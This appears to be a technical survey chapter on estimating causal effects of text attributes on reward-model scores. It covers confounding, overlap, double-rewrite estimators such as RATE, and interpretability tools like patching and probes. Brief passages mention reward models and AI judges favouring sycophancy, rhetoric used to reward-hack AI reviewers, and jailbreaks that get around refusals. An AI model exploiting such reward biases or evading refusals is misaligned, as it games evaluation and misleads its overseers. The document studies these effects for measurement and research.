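If a classifier can detect Markdown from the embedding with an error rate of 1%, at most 10% of responses have a propensity score between 0.1 and 0.9. The others have hardly any comparable responses of the opposite kind.

### What to keep and what to discard

Erasing everything that predicts the attribute restores overlap, but it also erases the confounders, because they predict the attribute too. Neubrander and colleagues showed this on simulated documents with a true effect of 0.5, where the naive difference had a bias of 0.110. They represented each document by its mix of topics and applied LEACE, a method that removes all linear information about a concept from a representation, and the bias was still 0.110. Without the erasure, nearly every document had a propensity score outside 0.1 to 0.9, and propensity weighting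 had a bias of 0.090.

Their remedy is to delete the words that define the attribute before computing the representation. "I loved this book" and "I hated this movie" then differ only in the product, which is a possible confounder. This reduced the bias to about 0.009. The method requires knowing which words define the attribute. That is feasible for hedging or positive sentiment but much harder for helpfulness.

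Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, express the trade-off as a bound on the bias:

|bias| ≤ σ · ν · C_Y · C_D

Here σ is the typical error in predicting the outcome, and ν is the typical size of the weights, which grows as overlap gets worse. The analyst chooses C_Y, which represents how much the omitted parts of the text would improve the outcome predictions, and C_D, which represents how much they would change the weights. A richer representation tends to lower σ and raise ν.

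One test used Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs for which a clinical trial had measured the difference in effect. Compressing two of the embeddings to 200 dimensions improved overlap, barely affected prediction and moved both estimates inside the trial's confidence interval. This is only weak evidence for compression, because the estimates' own confidence intervals were wide enough to include zero.

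### Splitting the text into parts

Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, argue that the failure of overlap is only apparent, because adjustment does not require the whole text. They imagine a writer who chooses an attribute A, such as politeness, and other properties Z, such as the topic. The text then has three parts:

- X_A depends only on the attribute. Stock phrases such as "thank you" might belong here.
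- X_Z depends only on the other properties.
- X_A∧Z depends on both, like a tactful way of describing a particular fault.

Confounding occurs through X_Z and X_A∧Z, so the analyst should hold these fixed and discard X_A. If X_A was the part of the text that revealed the attribute, discarding it restores overlap. The estimand is a controlled direct effect, averaged over texts that have the attribute. It excludes any effect of politeness that occurs through changes in X_A∧Z.

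Nobody can mark these parts in a real email, so Gui and Veitch instead train a language model to predict the expected outcome from each text, both with the attribute (Q₁) and without it (Q₀). They adjust only for these two predictions, using them to estimate the propensity score and then applying double machine learning. If the assumptions hold, a polite email and a rude one with the same Q₀ and Q₁ are comparable, even if they are about different things.

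The method rests on three assumptions:

1. The text contains all common causes of the attribute and the outcome, and X_A affects the outcome only by conveying the attribute to the reader.
2. Texts with the same X_Z and X_A∧Z sometimes have the attribute and sometimes lack it.
3. Readers always perceive the attribute that the writer intended.

Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes. In eight settings with a true effect of 0 or 1, the average bias was between 0.002 and 0.114, compared with 0.076 to 0.563 when using the outcome predictions alone. The nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in only 57% to 87% of runs, but the intervals from outcome predictions alone almost never did. They also applied the method to consumer complaints about financial companies. Polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely than others to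 get a timely response, but after adjustment, they estimated that politeness raises the chance by 20 points.

A later test casts doubt on whether the method discards X_A. Neubrander and colleagues ran it on other Amazon reviews, with positive sentiment as the attribute, and only 2% to 6% of the propensity scores fell between 0.1 and 0.9. This is likely because the model learns Q₀ only from texts without the attribute, so it has to extrapolate Q₀ for a positive review. Nothing in the training stops the positive words from influencing that estimate, which can then reveal the attribute.

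### When the text comes before the treatment

Overlap is easier to achieve if the treatment is not in the text. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (Zhong, Keith and Field, 2026) treats text purely as a confounder and assumes that it was written before the treatment. For example, the topic of a news article may influence both whether people read it on a phone and whether they share it.

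Overlap can still fail in practice if the representation is too detailed. Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, simulated a single confounder with good overlap, then replaced it with many noisy proxies. The more proxies they used, the more often the estimated propensity scores came close to 0 or 1. Zhong and colleagues expected sparse autoencoders to help, since few features are active in any one text. Their pipeline has four steps:

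1. Compute an embedding of each text and train a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings. Theirs had 128 features, of which 32 were active at a time.
2. Predict the treatment from the features with a Lasso regression, whose penalty sets the coefficients of weak predictors to zero. Start with a strong penalty and relax it gradually, so that more features enter.
3. On held-out texts, test whether all 128 features predict the treatment better than the selected ones do. If they do, go back and add more. Otherwise, conclude that the treatment is independent of the remaining features given the selected ones.
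4. Adjust for the selected features, by matching or by double machine learning. The matching method divides each feature into a few ranges and compares only texts that fall in the same range on every selected feature.

Zhong and colleagues used real texts but simulated the treatments and outcomes, so they knew the true effect, which was always 2. Their first test used 18,331 newsgroup posts, and the confounder was whether a post was about computers. Such posts had an 88% chance of treatment, compared with 50% for others, and their outcomes were 0.5 higher. About a quarter of the posts were about computers, so these were roughly 37% of the treated posts and 7% of the untreated ones. The naive difference between treated and untreated posts should therefore be too high by about 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15, which matches the reported bias of 0.153. The pipeline received the posts but not the topic labels.

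| Method | Bias | How often the interval contained 2 | Treated posts retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.153 | 0% | – |
| Topic model, matching | 0.115 | 0% | 2.2% |
| All 128 features, matching | 0.036 | 91% | 0.3% |
| Selected features, matching | 0.031 | 65% | 15.3% |
| Raw embedding, double machine learning | 0.187 | 0% | – |
| All 128 features, double machine learning | 0.048 | 0% | – |
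| Selected features, double machine learning | 0.060 | 0% | – |

Adjusting for selected features and matching removed about four-fifths of the bias. Adjusting for the raw embedding was worse than not adjusting at all, possibly because the simple prediction models couldn't use it well.

Double machine learning had a low bias with the autoencoder features, but its intervals never contained the true effect of 2. With all 128 features, the bias and the root-mean-square error were both 0.048, so the estimates can have varied by only about 0.003 from run to run. An interval that reflects this variation runs from roughly 2.04 to 2.05. More posts would narrow the interval but not move it towards 2. Matching on all the features had nearly the same bias, but its intervals contained the true effect 91% of the time, partly because it kept only about 30 treated posts. With so few posts, its estimates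 varied by about 0.03 and its intervals were wider.

With feature selection, the analyst could keep about 50 times as many treated posts, but the estimates varied almost as much as before. The selected features changed between runs. In a version with three topics, the number selected ranged from 22 to 109 across ten runs. Intervals computed after selection probably don't account for this variation, which would explain why coverage fell to 65%.

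Matching estimates the effect among the treated posts that have a match, so retaining few texts can also change which effect is estimated. Here the effect was 2 for every post, so it didn't matter which ones went unmatched, but with real data the remaining 0.3% could be unusual.

The selected features' advantage over topic models depends on how the matching divides the features. The results in the table used cut-points at zero and at the median of the positive values. When Zhong and colleagues moved the upper cut-point to the 80th percentile, the topic model's bias fell from 0.115 to 0.041 and its coverage rose to 81%, while the selected features had a bias of 0.031 and a coverage of 56%.

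Results were mixed for 62,007 EU laws, each of which could have several of five subject labels. All five labels affected the outcome, and four also affected the treatment. The unadjusted bias was 0.286. Matching on selected features reduced it to 0.031 with 91% coverage, but retained only 0.4% of treated laws. The topic model had a similar bias (0.034) and retained 21% of treated laws, but its coverage was 59%. Double machine learning with autoencoder features had a bias of 0.13. Some combinations of labels had too few treated or untreated laws, and the model that predicts outcomes did not converge.

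The pipeline gives the analyst some warning signs. If the selection keeps nearly every feature, the autoencoder is probably too small, as happened with a 32-feature autoencoder in the more complex tests. The analyst can also read descriptions of the selected features. When the confounder was whether a post was about religion, the only feature selected in all 100 runs detected Bible citations. But the test in step 3 compares the selected features only with the rest of the autoencoder, so it cannot detect a confounder that the autoencoder missed altogether.

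### When the attribute and the reward come from the same text

If an analyst applies this pipeline to responses, with Markdown as the treatment and a reward model's score as the outcome, one assumption becomes easier to satisfy. The reward model receives only the prompt and the response, so nothing else can affect its score. Lin and colleagues point out that a similar guarantee for human ratings requires assigning judges to texts at random.

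Feature selection fails, however, when a feature encodes the treatment. Movva and colleagues found an autoencoder feature for Markdown formatting, and a Lasso regression that predicts Markdown would select such a feature first. If the feature detects Markdown perfectly, the other features add nothing to the prediction, so the independence test passes and selection stops. The adjustment set then contains the treatment and none of the confounders. Every range of the feature's values contains only formatted or only plain responses, so matching discards every response. Removing this feature by hand may not be enough, since other features might detect headings or bullet points.

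Zhong and colleagues' assumption that the text precedes the treatment also fails when the treatment is formatting, which may change other features of the response, such as its length or organisation. Adjusting for those features could then block part of the effect or open a path through a collider.

Gui and Veitch designed their method for attributes of the text, but two of its conditions don't suit reward models. The method assumes that X_A affects the outcome only by conveying the attribute, whereas a reward model may score two equally polite phrases differently. Their proof that the confidence intervals are valid also requires some variation in the outcome that the text and the attribute do not explain. Human ratings have such variation, but a reward model normally gives the same prompt and response the same score every time.

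It is safer to run the pipeline on the prompts, because they precede the response. The analyst can train the autoencoder on prompts, select the features that predict Markdown in the response, and match responses whose prompts are similar on those features. This removes confounding by the kind of question, and the estimate still includes any effect that formatting has through length. It doesn't remove confounding by differences between writers, such as when one model both formats heavily and knows more.

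In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, Wibisono and Wang (2026) change the question so that overlap holds by definition. They give each text a score between ε and 1 − ε for how strongly it displays a feature, such as the share of raters who would call it formal. Turning the feature on means drawing high-scoring texts more often, and turning it off means drawing low-scoring texts more often, while every text remains possible in both cases. But if formal texts are also longer, turning formality on brings in longer texts, so the result is not the effect of formality alone. Wibisono and Wang limit this problem by first separating content from style, then searching for influential features only in the style.

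Even a well-chosen representation can't separate properties that rarely occur apart. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes a dataset of 1,000 pieces of model reasoning with high reward and 1,000 with low reward. The high-reward pieces were longer. A feature that is more active in them could indicate that the reasoning is better, or merely that the model reached the end of its solution.

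### Generating texts that differ in one respect

If existing texts provide too little overlap, researchers can generate new ones. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) do this by changing a model's internal features while it writes. They start with labelled texts, such as civil and uncivil comments at city council meetings, and look for autoencoder features that distinguish the two groups. They then ask a language model to reply to a comment, and add a multiple of one feature's direction to the model's activations at every step. They repeat this at 25 strengths to get a series of replies to the same comment.

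The replies may differ in more than the chosen feature. In one example, the comment supported a ban on leaf blowers and the feature was insults. With no steering, the model's reply supported the ban. At a steering strength of 0.2, the reply was still polite but objected to the ban, and at 0.5 it was insulting. Comparing the first and last replies would therefore confuse the effect of insults with the effect of disagreement.

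Feldman and colleagues check each feature with two scores. The first measures how steadily the feature's intensity rises with the strength of steering, where intensity is how closely the model's activations align with the feature's direction. The second is a language model's rating of how coherent the replies are. They multiply the two scores and discard features with a low product. They reason that if stronger steering does not raise the feature proportionately, it is more likely to be changing something else. This check is indirect because neither score measures any other attribute, so a feature that steadily made replies both more insulting and more opposed to the ban would pass.

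They therefore also adjust for an embedding of each reply. The raw embedding predicts almost perfectly whether a reply has high or low intensity, so they first remove the information about the treatment from it. They mainly do this by predicting each dimension of the embedding from the treatment and subtracting the prediction. In simulations with a true effect of 5, the average bias was about 4 with raw embeddings and between 1.2 and 1.6 after the subtraction, depending on the language model.

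But the subtraction also removes much of the difference between groups that the adjustment is meant to account for. With only two levels of treatment, the best prediction for each dimension is the group's average, so after the subtraction both groups have the same average on every dimension. A linear regression that controls for the resulting variables gives exactly the naive difference, much as LEACE did for Neubrander and colleagues. If the insulting replies also oppose the ban more often, the analysis can no longer adjust for that average difference. More flexible models can use only the differences that remain, such as in how much the replies vary.

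The simulations could not reveal this problem. Feldman and colleagues generated the outcomes from the embeddings after the subtraction, so an average side effect of steering could not affect the outcome. The results are good evidence against adjusting for raw embeddings, but they don't establish that the corrected embeddings remove confounding by side effects.

A more direct check is to measure the side effects. Sood (2025), in *One Concept at a Time*, proposes this for pairs of texts meant to differ in a single concept. The analyst records how length, sentiment and topic change within each pair, and correlates these changes with movement along the concept's direction in the activations. If the correlations are strong, the analyst should not claim to have isolated the concept. Sood reports no experiments, and the check covers only the attributes the analyst measures. For the leaf-blower replies,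 it would have worked only if the analyst had rated each reply's stance on the ban.

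## Experiments that rewrite the response

The methods so far use existing responses in place of the missing one. Since a reward model can score any text, an analyst can instead create the missing response by changing the attribute in an existing one, then compare the two scores. The analyst doesn't need to list the confounders, since both versions share them. The data doesn't need overlap either. Even if every formatted answer in a dataset is correct, an analyst can strip the formatting from a correct answer.

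Rewriting works best for attributes that a short program can change. Lamparth and colleagues cite a finding that reward models score otherwise identical responses higher when the stated confidence appended to them is higher. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) reports that the reward model Skywork-V2-8B often favours redundant spacing. In one example, two answers about military takeovers differed only in extra space between words. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge, chose the answer with normal spacing, and the reward model chose the one with extra space.

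Changing sentiment, complexity or helpfulness means rewriting whole sentences. Researchers usually use a language model for this and instruct it to change nothing else, but it usually makes other changes too. Reber and colleagues observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever attribute it is supposed to change. If the reward model penalises typos, these corrections raise the score for a reason unrelated to the attribute, so the rewriting itself introduces a confounder.

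### Rewriting twice

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) deals with this by comparing two rewritten versions of each response, rather than a rewritten version with the original. It rewrites the response to change the attribute, then rewrites the result to change the attribute back. Let Re(y, w) be the text the rewriter produces from response y when instructed to set the attribute to w.

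| Estimator | Response has the attribute (W = 1) | Response lacks it (W = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)) | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y) |
| Double rewrite (RATE) | R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) |

The naive estimator is just the naive difference between the two groups, with no rewriting.

Averaging the middle column over all responses with the attribute gives the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT). Averaging the last column over the other responses gives the effect on the untreated (ATU). The overall average treatment effect is the average of the two, weighted by the number of responses in each group.

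In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, a review with typos scores −7.6. The first rewrite changes the attribute but also corrects the typos, and the score rises to −5.6. The second rewrite restores the attribute but not the typos, and the score stays at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an estimated effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 for the attribute. RATE compares the two rewrites instead and gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

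### Why the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues divide the properties of a response into the attribute W, properties Z that rewriting never changes (such as the topic), and properties ξ that it may change (such as typos). They then make two assumptions:

1. Rewriting replaces ξ with a random draw from a fixed distribution, which is the same whether the rewriter is adding the attribute or removing it.
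2. The reward is a sum, R = A(W, Z) + B(ξ), so the properties that rewriting disturbs contribute the same amount whatever the values of W and Z. (The prompt can affect both terms and is left out here.)

Take a response with the attribute. The first rewrite has W = 0 and some new value ξ₁, and the second has W = 1 and another new value ξ₂. RATE's difference is therefore

[A(1, Z) + B(ξ₂)] − [A(0, Z) + B(ξ₁)] = A(1, Z) − A(0, Z) + [B(ξ₂) − B(ξ₁)]

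Because ξ₁ and ξ₂ come from the same distribution, the last bracket averages to zero, leaving the effect of changing W while holding everything else fixed. With a single rewrite, the last bracket is B(ξ) − B(ξ₁), where ξ describes the original text. This does not average to zero if originals have more typos than rewritten texts, and collecting more responses doesn't change that.

The error in a single-rewrite estimate changes sign depending on whether the rewrite adds or removes the attribute. Suppose the attribute has no effect, typos lower the reward by 2 points, half of all responses have typos, and the rewriter always corrects them. The estimated effect is then −1 for responses with the attribute and +1 for the rest. If the two groups are equally large, the average is correctly zero, but the estimate for each group is wrong. An analyst studying length might conclude that the reward model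 scores medium-length answers highest, since shortening long answers and lengthening short ones both seemed to raise the reward.

### Placebo attributes and known effects

Researchers can test such a method on a placebo attribute, which cannot plausibly affect the outcome. Any effect the method estimates must then come from the data or the rewriting. Reber and colleagues used IMDB film reviews, chose starting with a vowel as the attribute, and made typos more common in the reviews that do. As an illustration, suppose that 80% of the vowel reviews and 20% of the others have typos, that typos again lower the reward by 2 points, and that the groups are equally large. The naive estimate would be −1.2, the single-rewrite estimate −0.6 and RATE's estimate 0. In the actual test, too, the typos strongly influenced the naive and single-rewrite estimates but not RATE's.

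The placebo test also exposes failures of the rewriter. One review began "In the tilte I write". The rewriter corrected the spelling but kept the first word, so the review still started with a vowel. Passing the test is weaker evidence that rewriting works for attributes like helpfulness. Changing a review's first word is a small edit that looks much the same in both directions, whereas making an answer unhelpful is very different from making one helpful.

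In a second test, Reber and colleagues used a small sentiment classifier, DistilBERT, as the reward model, with its confidence that a review was positive as the reward. The classifier is accurate, so they assumed that length has almost no effect on it. They drew samples of about 9,100 reviews with different correlations between length and sentiment, ranging from none, where half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long, to perfect, where every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive estimate of the effect of length grew large as the correlation increased, while RATE's stayed near zero. When the correlation was perfect, stratification and matching would have had no long and short reviews of the same sentiment to compare. RATE could still give an estimate because the rewriter supplied the missing short positive and long negative reviews.

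A similar test used ArmoRM, an actual reward model, and 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of rated answers. Reber and colleagues varied the correlation between helpfulness and complexity. RATE's estimate was again stable and the naive one was not, but this time the true effect was unknown. Stability rules out only some kinds of error. If the rewriter also made answers slightly more accurate whenever it made them more complex, RATE would give about the same wrong estimate in every sample.

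### Length effects in real reward models

Reber and colleagues also compared the naive estimates with RATE's for three reward models from 2024 or earlier. The naive estimate of the effect of length on FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM was much larger than RATE's, so much of this model's apparent length bias came from other differences between long and short answers. A later model, OffsetBias, was designed to correct several biases in FsfairX, including this one. By RATE's estimate it did remove the length bias, but there was less to remove than the naive figures suggested, so the improvement was smaller than it looked. OffsetBias had also begun to penalise complexity, which ArmoRM, the third model, did not. (Some newer models have overcorrected for length, according to *One Bias After Another*.)

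The second rewrite made a large difference on ELI5, a dataset of simple explanations from Reddit. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers, four long and four short, with their ArmoRM scores. Readers can use these to calculate each estimate of the effect of length.

| Estimator | Long answers (ATT) | Short answers (ATU) | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | – | – | 0.014 |
| Single rewrite | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.019 |
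| Double rewrite | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Eight answers are far too few to establish the size of the effect, but they show clearly where the single rewrite goes wrong. One short answer about video game controls had no capital letters and scored 0.117. The rewriter lengthened and tidied it, which raised the score to 0.155. When the rewriter shortened it again, the score fell only to 0.147, so most of the increase came from something other than length.

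RATE is also cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost about $60.

### Comparing reward models with people

A feature's effect on the reward is a fault only if it differs from how people would judge. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE's double rewrites to compare the reward with human judgments for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o exaggerated the feature in ordinary answers to 100 questions, then rewrote each result to remove it. Three people judged each pair of rewritten versions, and the majority decided.

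The preference models favoured the version with list formatting 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. People usually liked the lists too, and the reward models disagreed with the majority on only about 15% of those pairs, so the higher rate for lists does not by itself show a worse bias. The reward models disagreed with the majority on more than 50% of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. Language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

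People and models saw the same pairs, so their disagreement is real even if the rewrites were imperfect, but it is harder to attribute that disagreement to the named feature. To illustrate length, Bharadwaj and colleagues turn a short sentence on the benefits of exercise into a long one that recommends 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, which also adds information and jargon. They acknowledge that some of the disagreement may also come from noise in the human judgments. Because they always started from ordinary answers, their results show the effect of adding a feature, which may differ from the effect of removing it.

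### When the errors do not cancel

RATE's first assumption fails if one direction of rewriting causes a side effect that the other does not. In one of Reber and colleagues' samples, the original answer listed what a degree in criminal justice is able to do for a student. To make the sentiment negative, GPT-4o changed "able" to "unable", and the ArmoRM score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The second rewrite raised it to 0.109. RATE counts the difference of 0.070 between the two rewrites as an effect of sentiment, but the negative version is probably also false, and the reward model may have penalised that. Rewriting twice can't cancel such a penalty because it would affect only the negative version.

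Some texts cannot be sensibly rewritten to change the attribute being studied. For example, when GPT-4o was asked to give a neutral question about folding clothes a positive tone and then a negative one, it ended up describing the clothes as "annoyingly the same size".

Helpfulness is harder still, because an unhelpful version usually leaves out information that the rewriter can't recover. One HelpSteer response summarised the treatment options for anxiety and scored 0.164. The unhelpful version was "There are pills and talking", which scored 0.047. When GPT-4o was instructed to make this helpful, it returned a request for more details about what the user needed, and the score fell to 0.040. Seven of the eight printed samples for this attribute start from a helpful response. In three of the seven, the restored version scored below the unhelpful one, and the average difference over all seven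 is about zero. It is more likely that the second rewrite often failed to restore helpfulness than that ArmoRM doesn't reward it in these responses. Reber and colleagues note that their rewriter wasn't given the prompt, which may matter for helpfulness, and that safety-trained models tend to avoid making text unhelpful.

The first assumption also requires that the side effects of rewriting not accumulate from one rewrite to the next. If each rewrite adds polish that raises the score by half a point, the second rewrite scores half a point higher than the first from polish alone. RATE then overstates the effect by 0.5 for responses that originally had the attribute and understates it by 0.5 for the others. An analyst can check for this by rewriting a third time. The third rewrite should have the same average score as the first, since both have the same value of the attribute.

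The second assumption, additivity, is a stronger claim about the reward model than it may seem. Suppose that positive sentiment adds 2 points to the score of a clean review, but typos subtract 3 points from a positive review and 1 from a negative one. Sentiment then makes no difference to the score of a review with typos. RATE would still estimate an effect of 2, because it compares two clean texts. That is the correct effect for clean text, but the analyst wanted the effect for the original reviews.

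RATE compares texts that a language model has written, and reward models may score these differently from ordinary text. *reWordBench* (2025) found that leading reward models perform substantially worse after rewording that should not affect the ranking. If a reward model is that sensitive to wording, effects measured on GPT-4o's prose may not hold for a forum post or another model's answers.

### Other controls for the effect of editing

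Editing less is an alternative to correcting for the edits. *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts with two responses to the same prompt and looks for a behaviour that is clearly present in the higher-scoring one and weak or absent in the other. A language model quotes the passages where the behaviour occurs. The rewriter then removes the behaviour from the higher-scoring response and adds it to the other, changing other text only where coherence requires it. If every edit lowers the score by the same small amount, averaging the two effects cancels that error, for the same reason that the single-rewrite errors cancelled in equal groups. But the procedure tests only behaviours found in the higher-scoring response, so the results describe those cases and not how the reward model responds to the behaviour in general.

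Another design makes two opposite rewrites of the same original. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) does this with scientific papers, changing one dimension of the rhetoric in a positive or negative direction and comparing the scores that AI reviewers give. Each version has been through the rewriter only once, so polish can't accumulate, and neither has to be reconstructed from a damaged text as in the anxiety example. The design is weaker when the original already has the attribute. A rewriter asked to make a positive review positive may hardly change it, but has to change it extensively to make it negative.

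A placebo edit is useful when the change involves a specific passage. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) studies systems that answer questions from retrieved documents after a language model has rewritten them. To find out how much it matters that the rewritten text contains the correct answer, the researchers replaced the answer with a mask. In a second version they masked a different passage. The estimate is

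(change after masking the answer) − (change after masking something else)

Both versions contain a mask, so any general harm from having one cancels.

Such controls can completely change a conclusion. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) examines how often a model cites doctored passages. One condition used only passages that the model already cited, so the citation rate without doctoring was 100%. Even a high rate after doctoring could therefore only mean that doctoring had reduced citations or left them unchanged. In *CHASE* (2026), which repeatedly rewrites documents to improve their search ranking, the agreement between quality and ranking among news articles fell by 0.104. It still fell by 0.036 when the rewriting used random targets instead of ones meant to improve ranking, so about a third of the decline may come from repeated rewriting alone.

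These subtractions work because errors of opposite sign cancel in an average. *VoirDire* (2026) rewrites responses to find out which irrelevant attributes influence AI judges, but it works with squares and products of the differences, so random rewriting errors add up even if they average to zero. The paper shows that the error in the directions it recovers is at most 2ρ/λ, where ρ is a bound on the contribution of the rewriting errors and λ is the strength of the weakest effect it needs to detect. If ρ is a tenth of λ, the error is at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

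### Counterfactuals without a ground truth

None of these controls can show what a response would have been if only the attribute had been different. Before language models could rewrite text reliably, researchers asked people to write the altered version. *CEBaB* (Abraham and D'Oosterlinck, 2022) is a benchmark built from short restaurant reviews in which people changed the verdict on the food, noise, ambiance or service. It expanded 2,299 original reviews to 15,089 texts, and five crowdworkers rated the sentiment of each one. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) calls the edited reviews "approximate counterfactuals", since a person who changes the verdict on the food may also change the tone or add a detail.

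Language models' edits predicted the effects measured from human edits in this benchmark better than matching with existing reviews did. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue in *LIBERTy* that the benchmark mostly measures how well a language model imitates human editing. People and models both make the smallest change that fits the instruction, so their edits agree even if the writer would have written something different.

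Toker and colleagues therefore constructed texts with known counterfactuals. They wrote a causal graph with explicit equations, in which, for example, a job applicant's gender affects education and work experience. They had GPT-4o turn each set of values into a personal statement, with random sampling switched off and a fixed persona and template. To produce the counterfactual, they changed one value, used the equations to update everything it affects, and had GPT-4o write a new statement with the same persona and template. They did the same for nurses' interviews about workplace violence and for posts describing symptoms.

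On these texts the ranking of methods was reversed.

| Method | Error (0 is perfect) | How often it orders two effects correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Edits by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 49% |
| Best matching method | 0.34 | 74% |

Guessing would order two effects correctly about half the time, so the edits were useless for deciding which of two changes matters more.

Part of the failure may come from a difference in estimand. In the job applications, gender affects an applicant's quality label only through variables such as education and experience. Toker and colleagues' counterfactual changes these mediators too, so it measures a total effect, while a minimal edit changes little besides the gender. If this difference explained the whole failure, Gemini should have done better with a prompt that identified the mediators and let them vary. Toker and colleagues call that prompt the best of their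 four, but in their averages the prompt that holds every other concept fixed did better, with an error of 0.54 against 0.57 and 58% of orderings correct against 54%. When the mediators could vary, Gemini had to predict how they would change, and its predictions were probably poor.

These results don't establish how accurate RATE is, because RATE is meant to estimate the direct effect and none of the eight methods in the benchmark rewrites twice. Researchers could run a fairer test with the same generator by changing one concept, keeping all the others at their original values, and using the resulting texts to check both single and double rewrites.

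## Correlation and intervention inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's activations can change them directly without changing the text. This avoids side effects of rewriting, such as corrected typos, but researchers then face the difficulty of working out what the numbers in an activation represent.

### Known wiring, unknown concepts

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes a neural network as a complete causal graph. Each component is a node, each connection is an arrow, and together they determine how an input becomes an output. Few sciences have a graph this complete. But researchers usually want to make claims about concepts, such as length, harm or flattery, and nobody has a causal graph connecting them.

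An earlier concept can confound the relationship between a later feature and the output. Suppose a model receives both harmful and harmless requests. An early layer detects harm, which makes refusal more likely and also tends to activate a feature in a later layer. The feature then correlates with refusal even though it has no effect on it.

| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 180, of which 171 refused | 20, of which 19 refused |
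| Harmless requests | 80, of which 4 refused | 720, of which 36 refused |

The model refuses 67% of requests when the feature is active and 7% when it is inactive, so a probe that reads the feature predicts refusal well. But the model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones whether or not the feature is active, so switching the feature on or off would not change how often it refuses.

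Stratifying by harm solves the problem here because the analyst knows that harm is the confounder and has labels for it. An analyst without that knowledge can't adjust for everything in the earlier layer instead, because the model computes the later layer entirely from the earlier one. Two runs with the same earlier activations also have the same later activations, so overlap fails completely. Adjusting for only a few autoencoder features of the earlier layer would restore some overlap but might leave out the confounder.

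### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues use refusal to show how far a probe, an intervention and a counterfactual can each take a researcher.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claims it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | The model represents refusal here, or this layer computes it |
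| Replacing the layer's activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the mechanism of refusal, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) |
| On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, a certain change to the activations produces a refusal | The change would have caused a refusal in that run | The same change would work on other prompts |

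Even a claim that information is decodable needs a control, because a flexible probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, recommends training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy from the original probe's. It describes probes as a good source of hypotheses for causal tests but a poor basis for judging whether a model is safe.

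A counterfactual about an activation is unusually easy to check, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the same random seed and change that activation. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to check. To find out whether a model would have refused a request if it had recognised it as harmful, the researcher has to decide which activations that recognition would have changed.

### Patching and ablation

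Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. In Mueller's example, a model should continue "The manager" with "is" and "The managers" with "are". A researcher runs the plural version and stores the output of one component, then runs the singular version with the stored output in place of the component's own. If the model's preference for "is" over "are" falls, later layers respond to what this component computed from the plural noun.

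In causal graph notation, patching is do(h = h̃), where h is the component's normal output and h̃ is the copied one. It removes the arrows from earlier layers into the component, so an earlier concept can no longer make the component and the output vary together. Patching the later feature in the refusal example would leave the refusal rates at 95% and 5%, which would show that the correlation came from confounding.

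Ablation replaces a component's output with a neutral value, such as zero or the component's average over many texts. The average may be a value the model never produces. Mueller mentions a pair of neurons whose activations lie on a circle, so their average is at the centre, a point no actual input would produce.

Intervening removes confounding by earlier concepts, but conclusions about mechanisms need further assumptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists three for patching: the patched components account for all the causal pathways, patching doesn't activate pathways that are normally dormant, and the measured output reflects the behaviour of interest.

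Redundancy is the usual reason that interventions fail to identify every cause. If two people throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock would break it, the bottle still breaks when one of them is stopped, so a researcher who tests one cause at a time will conclude that neither rock mattered. Some language models have backup components that take over when a researcher disables the main one. Mueller therefore recommends also activating components that are normally inactive, to see whether they can produce the behaviour. He concedes that exact redundancy, with both causes active at once, has not been demonstrated in large language models. Effects usually add up, so each component's share can be measured.

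Researchers who join several such measurements into a circuit face another problem, because component A can affect component B, and B can affect the output, without A affecting the output. Similarly, a hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards him, and survives because he ducked, but the boulder did not cause him to survive.

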